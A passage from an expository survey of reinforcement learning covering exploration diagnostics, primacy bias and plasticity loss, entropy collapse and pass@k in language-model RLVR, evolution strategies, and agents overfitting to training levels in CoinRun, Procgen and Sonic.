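Retraining also sampled rewarded steps more often than they occurred in the data, so removing the bonus may not account for the whole gain. But starting from scratch doesn't explain the gain by itself, because a policy that Mark and colleagues retrained from scratch with the bonus did substantially worse. The learning algorithm mattered too. Theirs was cautious about actions missing from the data, and when they replaced it with a standard one, the value estimates exploded and the policy learned nothing useful from the same data. A large difference in an agent with a bonus can therefore mean that the agent is pursuing the bonus, that it can't learn from its data, or both, and retraining without the bonus is a reasonable way to find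 out which.

Larger networks also widened the difference. In the Atari games BattleZone and NameThisGame, Berseth replaced the usual network of three convolutional layers with ResNet-18, a much deeper image network. On HalfCheetah, the difference grew as the number of layers rose from 4 to 256. The larger Atari networks produced better episodes, which suggests that poor exploration is not the main obstacle to using larger networks in reinforcement learning.

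### Lucky episodes and behaviour the agent never found

In a game with chance events, the best episodes may just be the luckiest. Suppose an agent already plays as well as possible, and chance makes its returns normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Its best 5% of episodes will average about 162, so the estimator will show a difference of 62 even though the agent has nothing left to learn. Averaging the top 5% gives a less extreme estimate than taking the single best episode, but it still selects lucky episodes.

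Training harder on such episodes can make an agent worse. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. An agent that copies the episodes with a reward of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17. The paper's remedy is to group episodes by the agent's behaviour, ignoring chance outcomes, and to judge each episode by the average return of its group. The agent then learned to choose the action that always gives 1.

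The same averaging should make Berseth's estimator more reliable. In a simulator, a researcher could also replay the actions from the best episodes under new random seeds and measure how much of the return remains. This would undervalue behaviour that depends on reacting to chance events, but it would show when a high return came from a lucky gamble.

A small difference is also ambiguous because the estimator uses only what the agent has experienced. In the 20-step chain, the agent that has learned to go left every time earns 0, and its recent episodes earn 0 too, so the difference is 0. The difference is also about 0 for an agent that reliably opens the chest. If a mouse has never found the cheese, V̂*, V_θ and V₀ are all 0, and the normalized version becomes 0/0.

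To show that better behaviour exists, a researcher needs outside evidence, such as a human score, a known best return or another run of the same algorithm. In the Seaquest experiment described earlier, the stalled runs look poor only because runs with other seeds scored far higher.

Rare successes are also hard to classify. If a mouse finds the cheese once in 1,000 episodes, its best 5% is 50 episodes with an average return of 0.02, which suggests it found almost nothing, even though its single best episode earned the full return of 1. One success may be too little to learn from, in which case better exploration and better learning from rare events could both help.

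### Giving the same data to a fresh network

A more direct test is to give a failing agent's data to a new agent. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues ran this test in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They trained it with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, and updated the network nine times per step instead of once. The agent performed poorly. They then gave its buffer to an otherwise identical agent with new random weights, which improved quickly and approached the best possible performance.

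The new agent also collected its own data, so the test doesn't completely isolate learning. But the old agent could collect data too, and it kept performing poorly. With Berseth's estimator, a few lucky episodes can be mistaken for a good policy. This test avoids that error because the new agent has to perform well itself.

Nikishin and colleagues call the cause primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. A replay buffer contributes to this bias because the oldest steps have been available to sample for longest. If an agent makes one update per step and samples evenly from all steps so far, then after a million steps it has used the 1,000th step about ten times as often as the 500,000th. In an extreme experiment, they collected 100 data points, updated the agent 100,000 times on them and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after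 almost a million new steps.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes resetting the last layers of the network, or all of a small network, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On 26 Atari games with little training data, resets raised a strong algorithm's typical score from 0.380 to 0.478, where 1 is human level. Emptying the buffer at each reset seriously hurt performance, so the useful information was in the stored data.

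### Loss of plasticity

Primacy bias belongs to a wider problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a comparison:

loss of plasticity = error of the used network − error of a fresh network

Both networks first train on the same new task. If the used network ends with an error of 0.30 and the fresh one with 0.10, the loss is the difference, 0.20.

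Reinforcement learning is prone to loss of plasticity because the data and the targets change whenever the policy does. Klein and colleagues describe one likely sequence in algorithms that learn values. Large, shifting targets cause large, unstable gradients, which make the weights grow. Large weights then make the error change so sharply that ordinary updates can overshoot. Some units may also saturate, giving almost the same output for every input and barely responding to training. Klein and colleagues survey more than 50 remedies and find that general methods, such as penalizing large weights, often beat methods designed specifically for plasticity.

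Researchers still disagree about the cause of plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) describes it as unknown and uses performance as a proxy for plasticity. But an agent can also perform poorly because it can't explore, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) points out, so that proxy is risky here. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes mathematically and offers a remedy for one of them, gradients that weaken during training.

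Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three simulated robots and added noise (random errors) to the agent's observations. Across the three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with the noise, though on the easiest task noise helped the network stay plastic. In the worst failure, the agent's value estimates grew out of control. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that preventing this matters more than preventing gradual plasticity loss.

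In some agents, a collapse of exploration seems to cause the learning failure. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO agents that draw each action from a bell curve. The network sets the centre of the curve, and the curve's width, σ, determines how much the agent explores. As σ shrinks, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the objective grows roughly as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes at least about 10 times as large and the curvature about 100 times, so a step size that used to work can wreck the policy.

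Grieco and colleagues tested this on Slippery Ant, a standard benchmark for loss of plasticity in which the friction under a simulated robot changes every two million steps. Ordinary PPO collapses on this benchmark, while a version with a penalty on large weights keeps learning. They recorded how σ changed in the penalized version and imposed the same schedule on ordinary PPO. Over 100 seeds, ordinary PPO with this schedule did as well as the penalized version. A well-known method that keeps resetting little-used units scored 20% lower once they removed the exploration noise from the final policies, although Dohare and colleagues had found it the better method in 2024.

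Lowering the learning rate as σ shrank prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled at just over 2,000, about half of what the other methods reached. Grieco and colleagues also locked a joint of a simulated robot arm that had already learned to reach for targets. Resetting σ to its initial value let the arm adapt within about 100 training iterations, and the retrained policy also did better on a real arm than policies trained without the reset.

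## How language models stop exploring during reinforcement learning

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the model is a policy in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers train these models on mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

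Each problem is a level. The model has a big advantage over the mouse because its earlier training on text already lets it solve some of the problems. But it still learns only from its own answers, and training tends to make those answers more and more alike.

### Learning from a group of answers

Most RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the algorithm gives answer i an advantage of

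Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so a useless paragraph in a correct answer becomes more probable too.

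If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as one of two fundamental limits of RLVR. On a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a success with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so about 98.4% of groups teach the policy nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning give no signal.

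GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. With the usual setting of 0.2, it stops pushing a token's probability up at 20% above its old value and stops pushing it down at 20% below. A token at 1% can therefore rise to about 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%.

### Entropy collapse

Researchers track exploration through policy entropy, averaged over the tokens the model writes. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps in a 4-billion-parameter model learning to answer questions with a search engine. If the model were choosing between two tokens, that would be a change in the likelier token's probability from about 95% to 99%. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a steeper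 fall in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps.

Verma describes the collapse as a feedback loop. Reinforcing successful answers concentrates probability on them, so the next group of answers is less varied and contains fewer new kinds of success. The update then reinforces an even narrower set. Eventually the answers in a group are so similar that they nearly all get the same reward, so the advantages disappear and learning stalls. The training run doesn't crash, and continuing it makes the collapse worse.

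A formula describes a single step of this loop. For a simplified policy, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the change in entropy as

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, pA)

where p is a token's probability, A is its advantage and η is the step size. Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also have the higher advantages. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Raising the likely token to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the rare one to 15% increases it to 0.42. A pretrained model's favourite tokens are often good ones, so training mostly does the former. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked a covariance formula of this kind on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, and it predicted the direction of the change in 42.

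The limits on each update also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. The upper limit may reduce entropy because, in Xu and colleagues' measurements, the updates it blocks tend to be ones that would have increased entropy, such as those that make a rare but useful token more likely.

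### Measuring what the model can still solve

Falling entropy doesn't show whether the model has lost anything useful. For that, researchers measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%. In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k by sampling n answers, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, the estimate for pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

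A high pass@k is useful when a program can pick out the correct answer, for example by running tests on code. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research, in which an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with computing power spread over many candidate proofs.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time, as in this example with two problems.

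| (Invented numbers) | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success per try, problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success per try, problem B | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

### Base models overtake trained ones at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. On mathematics problems, it compares base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, and it makes similar before-and-after comparisons on coding and visual problems. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the models from before reinforcement learning caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one training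 run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. The base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved them in 23.5% of single tries and solved all 29 within 64 tries.

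Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 also helped a little. A penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k, presumably because those solutions contained reasoning the base model would almost never have produced.

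### Can training add new abilities?

One objection is that a model can succeed by lucky guessing when k is large. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random 256 times would produce the right one at least once about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and checked solutions to the hardest questions by hand. The base model had at least one properly reasoned answer for 24 of 25 such school mathematics questions. That sample is small, but guessing can't explain their coding results, because an answer there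 must pass a set of tests.

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training and finds that some unsolved ones become solvable, mostly early on, but losses build up later and outweigh these gains. When the model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight initial tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model may already have been able to solve some of these problems, since a model that succeeds on 5% of tries has a 66% chance of failing eight in a row.

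*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest counterexample. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in a family called Manufactoria-HAS, even with 128 tries at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

If RLVR only sharpened the probabilities the base model already had, sharpening them directly should work about as well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by sampling the base model's answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On harder AIME problems, the sharpening gave no consistent gain. They tested one configuration with a limit on answer length, so a better sampler might do more.

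Together, these results suggest that ordinary RLVR mostly redistributes probability among answers that the base model already produces, but can add new abilities when training gives the model some success to build on. The experiments use models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how common such gains are in the largest models.

### A few choices account for most of the gain

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the decisions that training changes. On 120 AIME problems, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Across 16 answers to the same problem, the base model used an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model used 3.2. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" produced 35% of the gain in pass@1.

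Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but took the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. These answers also all began with "Alright", so the later replacements added another 56% of the gain, more than the opening achieved alone. At k = 256, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The method runs both models at every step, so they use it for diagnosis. The results show that most of the accuracy gain is possible without losing as much variety as the trained model did.

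Language models seem to lose variety mostly at the start of a solution. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines this loss in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Training shifted the probabilities of the opening choice 11 to 16 times more than those of later steps. The model could still carry out the approaches it had stopped choosing, and changes aimed at the opening restored up to 38% of the lost coverage without lowering pass@1.

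### Keeping entropy up

The simplest remedy is the entropy bonus described earlier, applied to every token. Verma found no setting that stayed stable. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, and a large one made the model write incoherent text. The method is poorly suited to language models because they have so many possible tokens, most of them nonsense at any given point. It also raises entropy where only one word makes sense.

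Clip-Higher raises the upper limit on updates from 20% to 28%, so the probability of useful rare tokens can rise further. In Verma's runs, it delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead skips the update for a few tokens whose probability and advantage rise together most strongly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a related method, KL-Cov, which penalizes changes to such tokens. Verma applied Clip-Cov to only 0.02% of tokens. Entropy fluctuated before settling, and was still about 0.64 after 750 steps. This version of the search agent was also the most accurate, though its measured accuracy differed between Verma's two sets of 500-question tests.

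Xu and colleagues balance the updates directly. For each batch, they estimate how much the updates would lower entropy in total, D, and how much they would raise it, I. They multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, where

λ = (D − I)/(D + I)

If D = 3 and I = 1, then λ = 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. Across two models and six mathematics benchmarks, this method had the best overall performance and the steadiest entropy of the methods compared.

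*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encourages entropy mainly where several tokens are plausible, and adds a penalty if entropy in those places drops too low. On five benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 41.6 when it answered by majority vote over several tries, compared with 35.5 for GRPO. Removing either part of the method lowered the score by about three points. The benefit was mostly in majority voting, since average accuracy on a single try was 32.7, barely above the 32.4 of the best rival method.

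The strength of a bonus also depends on where it enters the calculation. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies training without an answer key, where the model gets a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In the paper's simplified model, a bonus for rare answers prevents collapse if its weight exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.37 for a group of G = 16. The weight must be two to three times as large if the designer adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. In a test on mathematics problems, the bonus raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many answers the user can sample for each problem.

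### Total entropy is a poor guide

Entropy can fall because the model has stopped making mistakes, or because it has stopped using good alternatives. Yu and colleagues separate these cases with an exact formula for the entropy of whole answers:

H = H(correct or wrong) + p × H(correct answers) + (1 − p) × H(wrong answers)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. H falls when probability moves away from many different wrong answers, but that variety isn't worth keeping. Even among correct answers, much of the variety may be different wordings of the same method.

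Yu and colleagues grouped correct answers by solution method and computed an effective number of methods, which is the exponential of the entropy over those groups. Two equally common methods give an effective number of 2. If training shifts them to 90% and 10%, the number falls to 1.38, and the model has kept 69% of its original variety. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter model. DAPO is a version of GRPO that includes Clip-Higher. EP-GRPO and GTPO are versions that use entropy to adjust the updates.

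| Training method | MATH-500 accuracy, one try | MATH-500 pass@64 | Variety of methods kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training and still nearly doubled the model's accuracy. DAPO was the most accurate on a single try, although it kept less variety than most methods. Models that kept more variety tended to have higher pass@64, but the evidence is five or six trained models at each size, with one run of each.

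Clip-Cov is missing from the table because its 7-billion-parameter run broke down. Accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as answers reached the length limit and almost none contained a final result. Because every answer was wrong in nearly every group, GRPO had no training signal to help the model recover.

### Evolution strategies

Another approach replaces the policy-gradient update. Evolution strategies make many copies of a model, add different random noise to the weights of each, and score the copies on the training problems. The new weights are

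θ + α × average of (zᵢεᵢ)

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, zᵢ is its standardized score and α is the step size. The weights therefore move towards the noise that helped.

Hayes and colleagues compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics, models trained with evolution strategies usually took the lead from k = 2 onwards, and on the harder benchmarks their base models never overtook them at any k tested. On three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with evolution strategies lost 24 problems that its base model had solved and gained 84. The version trained with reinforcement learning lost 106 and gained 52. On more than a quarter of those 106, the model kept giving the same few wrong answers. For the larger models, Hayes and colleagues compared against published reinforcement learning models, so differences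 in training could explain some of the gap.

Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies using the same amount of computation and found a clearer trade-off. GRPO improved pass@1 more, but after training on school mathematics it fell below the base model at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies improved all three measures on average. Using one method for half of the training run and the other for the rest combined some of their strengths.

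Both groups attribute the difference to searching over weights instead of individual answers. Hayes and colleagues argue that this favours weights that still work after small random changes, and that such weights keep a wider range of solutions. Ba and colleagues point out that different copies of a model together solve more problems than repeated tries with one copy. If two copies solve a problem 90% and 10% of the time, one try with each succeeds 91% of the time, while two tries with a single copy that solves it 50% of the time succeed 75% of the time. They prove that the final model can inherit this advantage only under certain conditions.

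### Underfitting or a narrower range

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the return on a training problem is the model's success rate on a single try. A model whose success rate on a problem rises from 30% to 90% is therefore not underfitting that problem, even if it now uses one method instead of three. Its correct answers are less varied, but this matters only if someone wants alternatives or needs the other methods for a different problem.

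Problem B in the earlier table is a case of underfitting. When the model's success rate on it was 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 answers contained a correct one, so the model could still have learned to solve it. Training on other problems lowered the success rate to 0.01%, at which only about 0.16% of groups contain a correct answer, so the model almost never gets a chance to learn from one.

Pass@k on the training problems can separate these cases. If the current model fails a problem in hundreds of tries but the base model sometimes solves it, training has lost the solution, and the designer could return to an earlier checkpoint or protect entropy on such problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues for controlling entropy selectively, because easy problems benefit from lower entropy while borderline ones need it preserved. If neither model ever solves the problem,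 the designer has to supply outside help, such as easier versions of the problem or a stronger model's solutions. Most published pass@k results come from test problems, so they show lost coverage but don't by themselves establish underfitting, because overfitting could also cause the loss.

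## How agents memorise their training levels

An overfitting mouse has learned a separate route for each training maze. If a maze always starts the same way and each move always has the same effect, a fixed list of moves solves it. The mouse then only has to recognise the maze, which takes very little information. Eight yes-or-no details can tell 200 mazes apart, since 2⁸ = 256, while a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers.

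The mouse can also link a single move to an irrelevant detail. If only one training maze has a dark floor, and the correct move at its first junction is left, then "turn left at the first junction if the floor is dark" always works in training. A memorised solution earns the same return as a general one, so the reward doesn't favour the general one.

### How many random seeds an agent needs

Researchers used to train and test most agents on the same levels, so memorising those levels did not lower an agent's test score. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) instead trained agents on 1 to 100 random seeds and tested them on 100 others. In their simulators, the seed determined how an episode began, including the position of any target, so each seed was in effect a level.

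On simple tasks, agents needed very few training seeds to generalise. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. The average return on new seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two, −53 after five and −50 after 100. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upwards, it needed about 10 seeds.

Harder tasks needed many more training seeds. When Zhang and colleagues placed five boxes at random and indicated which was the target, the agent controlling the arm still overfitted with 100 seeds. Agents balancing a pole on a cart overfitted when they received pictures, but not when they received four numbers describing the cart and pole. In another task, the agent uncovered an image piece by piece and had to identify what it showed. A gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 10,000 images.

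Zhang and colleagues also tested memorisation directly by randomising part of the reward. They divided the states into three regions and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. These numbers stayed the same for a given seed but differed between seeds. Agents trained on one seed learned even the random rewards, but pole-balancing agents trained on 100 seeds could not memorise them all and mostly learned the true reward, unless the experimenters had randomised every region.

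### Thousands of levels in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built to measure overfitting on a larger scale. The agent starts at the far left of each level and gets a reward only if it reaches a coin at the far right, past chasms, saws and moving enemies. A program generates each level from a seed, so it can produce a practically unlimited number of them. Langosco and colleagues later used CoinRun for the experiment in which they moved the coin.

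Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new level in every episode. They trained each agent for 256 million steps and repeated the experiment five times. They compared Nature-CNN, a simple image network with three convolutional layers, with IMPALA-CNN, a deeper one. The table gives the share of levels the agents solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
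| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but failed a third of the new ones. IMPALA-CNN needed fewer training levels to narrow this gap. With 4,000, its success rate was only 2 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 12 points for Nature-CNN. A deeper and wider version of IMPALA-CNN generalized even better, so a network with more capacity to memorise doesn't necessarily memorise more.

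The number of training levels needed to generalize also depends on the game. In a second game, the agent had to cross random mazes of up to 25 × 25 cells while seeing only the 9 × 9 patch around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that generalization is harder in this game because the agent must remember earlier parts of the maze.

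### Procgen and the danger of a fixed order

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun and Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

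Training at that scale takes a lot of compute, so the standard test trains agents on 500 levels per game, or 200 in an easier version, and measures their return on new levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition that used Procgen to compare entrants' algorithms.

Procgen also provides a baseline for the CoinRun results. Its version of CoinRun gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, and an agent trained with a blank screen still averages about 5. The two versions differ slightly, but solving 67% of new levels is clearly less impressive if an agent can solve about half of them without seeing the screen.

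Another experiment imitated most Atari games by starting every episode on the same first level and moving the agent through the rest in a fixed order as it completed them. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels. Cobbe and colleagues then tested the agents on levels in random order and found that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. High Atari scores like those in the earlier sections are therefore good evidence that an agent explored and learned, but not that it could handle new levels.

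Training on too few levels can cause underfitting as well as overfitting. In many Procgen games, the training return rose with the size of the training set once the set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which easy levels teach skills that also help on hard ones. They also chose one hard level from each of eight games and trained a separate PPO agent on each. All eight agents averaged a return of 0 after 200 million steps, because random play almost never reached a reward.

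### When the agent watches the clock

In the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog, a timer in the corner of the screen counts up as the character runs. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 Sonic levels and rewarded them for moving right. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agent's choices highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer could still reach the target training reward of 5,000, because on a familiar level the time indicates where the character is and what to do next.

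Covering this part of the screen during training raised the average reward on 11 new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The gain of about 10% is modest, but if the agent had been using the timer well, covering it should have lowered the reward.

Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, in which the agent relies on features of its observations that have nothing to do with how the game works. To study it separately, they kept the game itself fixed and changed only its appearance. In their model, an agent in state s on level θ observes

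h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f shows the state in the same way on every level, for example through the character and the enemies. g_θ shows it in a way that changes from level to level, for example through the background, and h combines the two. On a single training level, the agent can read the state from either part. In the simplest linear version, a policy that puts weight α on f and 1 − α on g_θ chooses the same actions for any α, so the training return is the same whichever part it uses. On a new level, only α = 1 still works. Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of this problem, ordinary gradient descent from a random start does not remove the unwanted part, so some gap between performance on training levels and new ones is unavoidable there.

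They then showed agents only the g_θ part, so the agents could succeed only by memorising. In one control task, Nature-CNN memorised 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA-CNN memorised two but not five. The largest of the three networks could not memorise even two. This supports the idea that a deeper network's structure steers training away from memorised solutions, and it is consistent with IMPALA-CNN's better results in CoinRun.

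Song and colleagues also trained 16 image networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen of them reached the full training score of 10, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3 to 6.5. Training scores therefore couldn't be used to predict which of these 13 would generalize best.

### Predicting the return can require recognising the level

An agent may need background details to predict its return even if it doesn't need them to choose its actions. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the Procgen game Ninja. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The agent finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50, and gets a reward of 10 at the end of each.

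In both levels, the correct first move is to go right, but the starting positions have different values. With γ = 0.99, for example, the first is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴ = 7.9 and the second 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.1. The agent can't see the end of the level yet, so it can only predict these values by recognising the level, perhaps by learning that a black background means a higher value.

Standard algorithms that learn from images usually train one network to output both the policy and the value estimate. The policy can then come to depend on features that the network develops to tell levels apart. When Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels, those trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but scored higher on new levels.

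This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because values are harder to fit on 10,000 levels than on 200, whatever the policy does. Their remedy, which uses separate networks for the value and the policy, is a better test. The policy gradient alone is too noisy to train the policy network well, so that network also learns to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage depends much less on how many steps remain than the value does.

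In four Procgen games, this algorithm did better on new levels than a version in which the policy network predicted the value instead. That version also did worse on training levels, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference. An extension called IDAAC also trains the policy network to keep information about how far the episode has progressed out of its features. It trains a second network to tell from those features which of two screens came first, and trains the policy network to make this impossible.

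Raileanu and Fergus expect this approach to help most when the agent sees only part of the level and episodes vary in length. They have no firm theoretical explanation of why predicting the advantage helps.

### Why the best policy in training can be wrong on new levels

The network could avoid all of these problems by learning the right features, but Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe another problem that better features can't completely solve. They imagine a robot zookeeper looking for the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so using the map is best. But if it would read only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows in a new zoo, even though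 using the map was better in every training zoo.

A guessing game gives a numerical example of the same thing. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has guessed 20 times. It knows the label of every training picture. For a new picture, suppose it should assign a probability of 50% to "shirt", 30% to "coat" and 20% to "dress".

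| Rule (invented probabilities) | Return, training pictures | Expected return, new picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always guess the likeliest label | 0 | −10 |
| Guess at random, without remembering earlier guesses | 0 | −1.9 |
| Guess the likeliest label, then rule it out if it is wrong | 0 | −0.7 |

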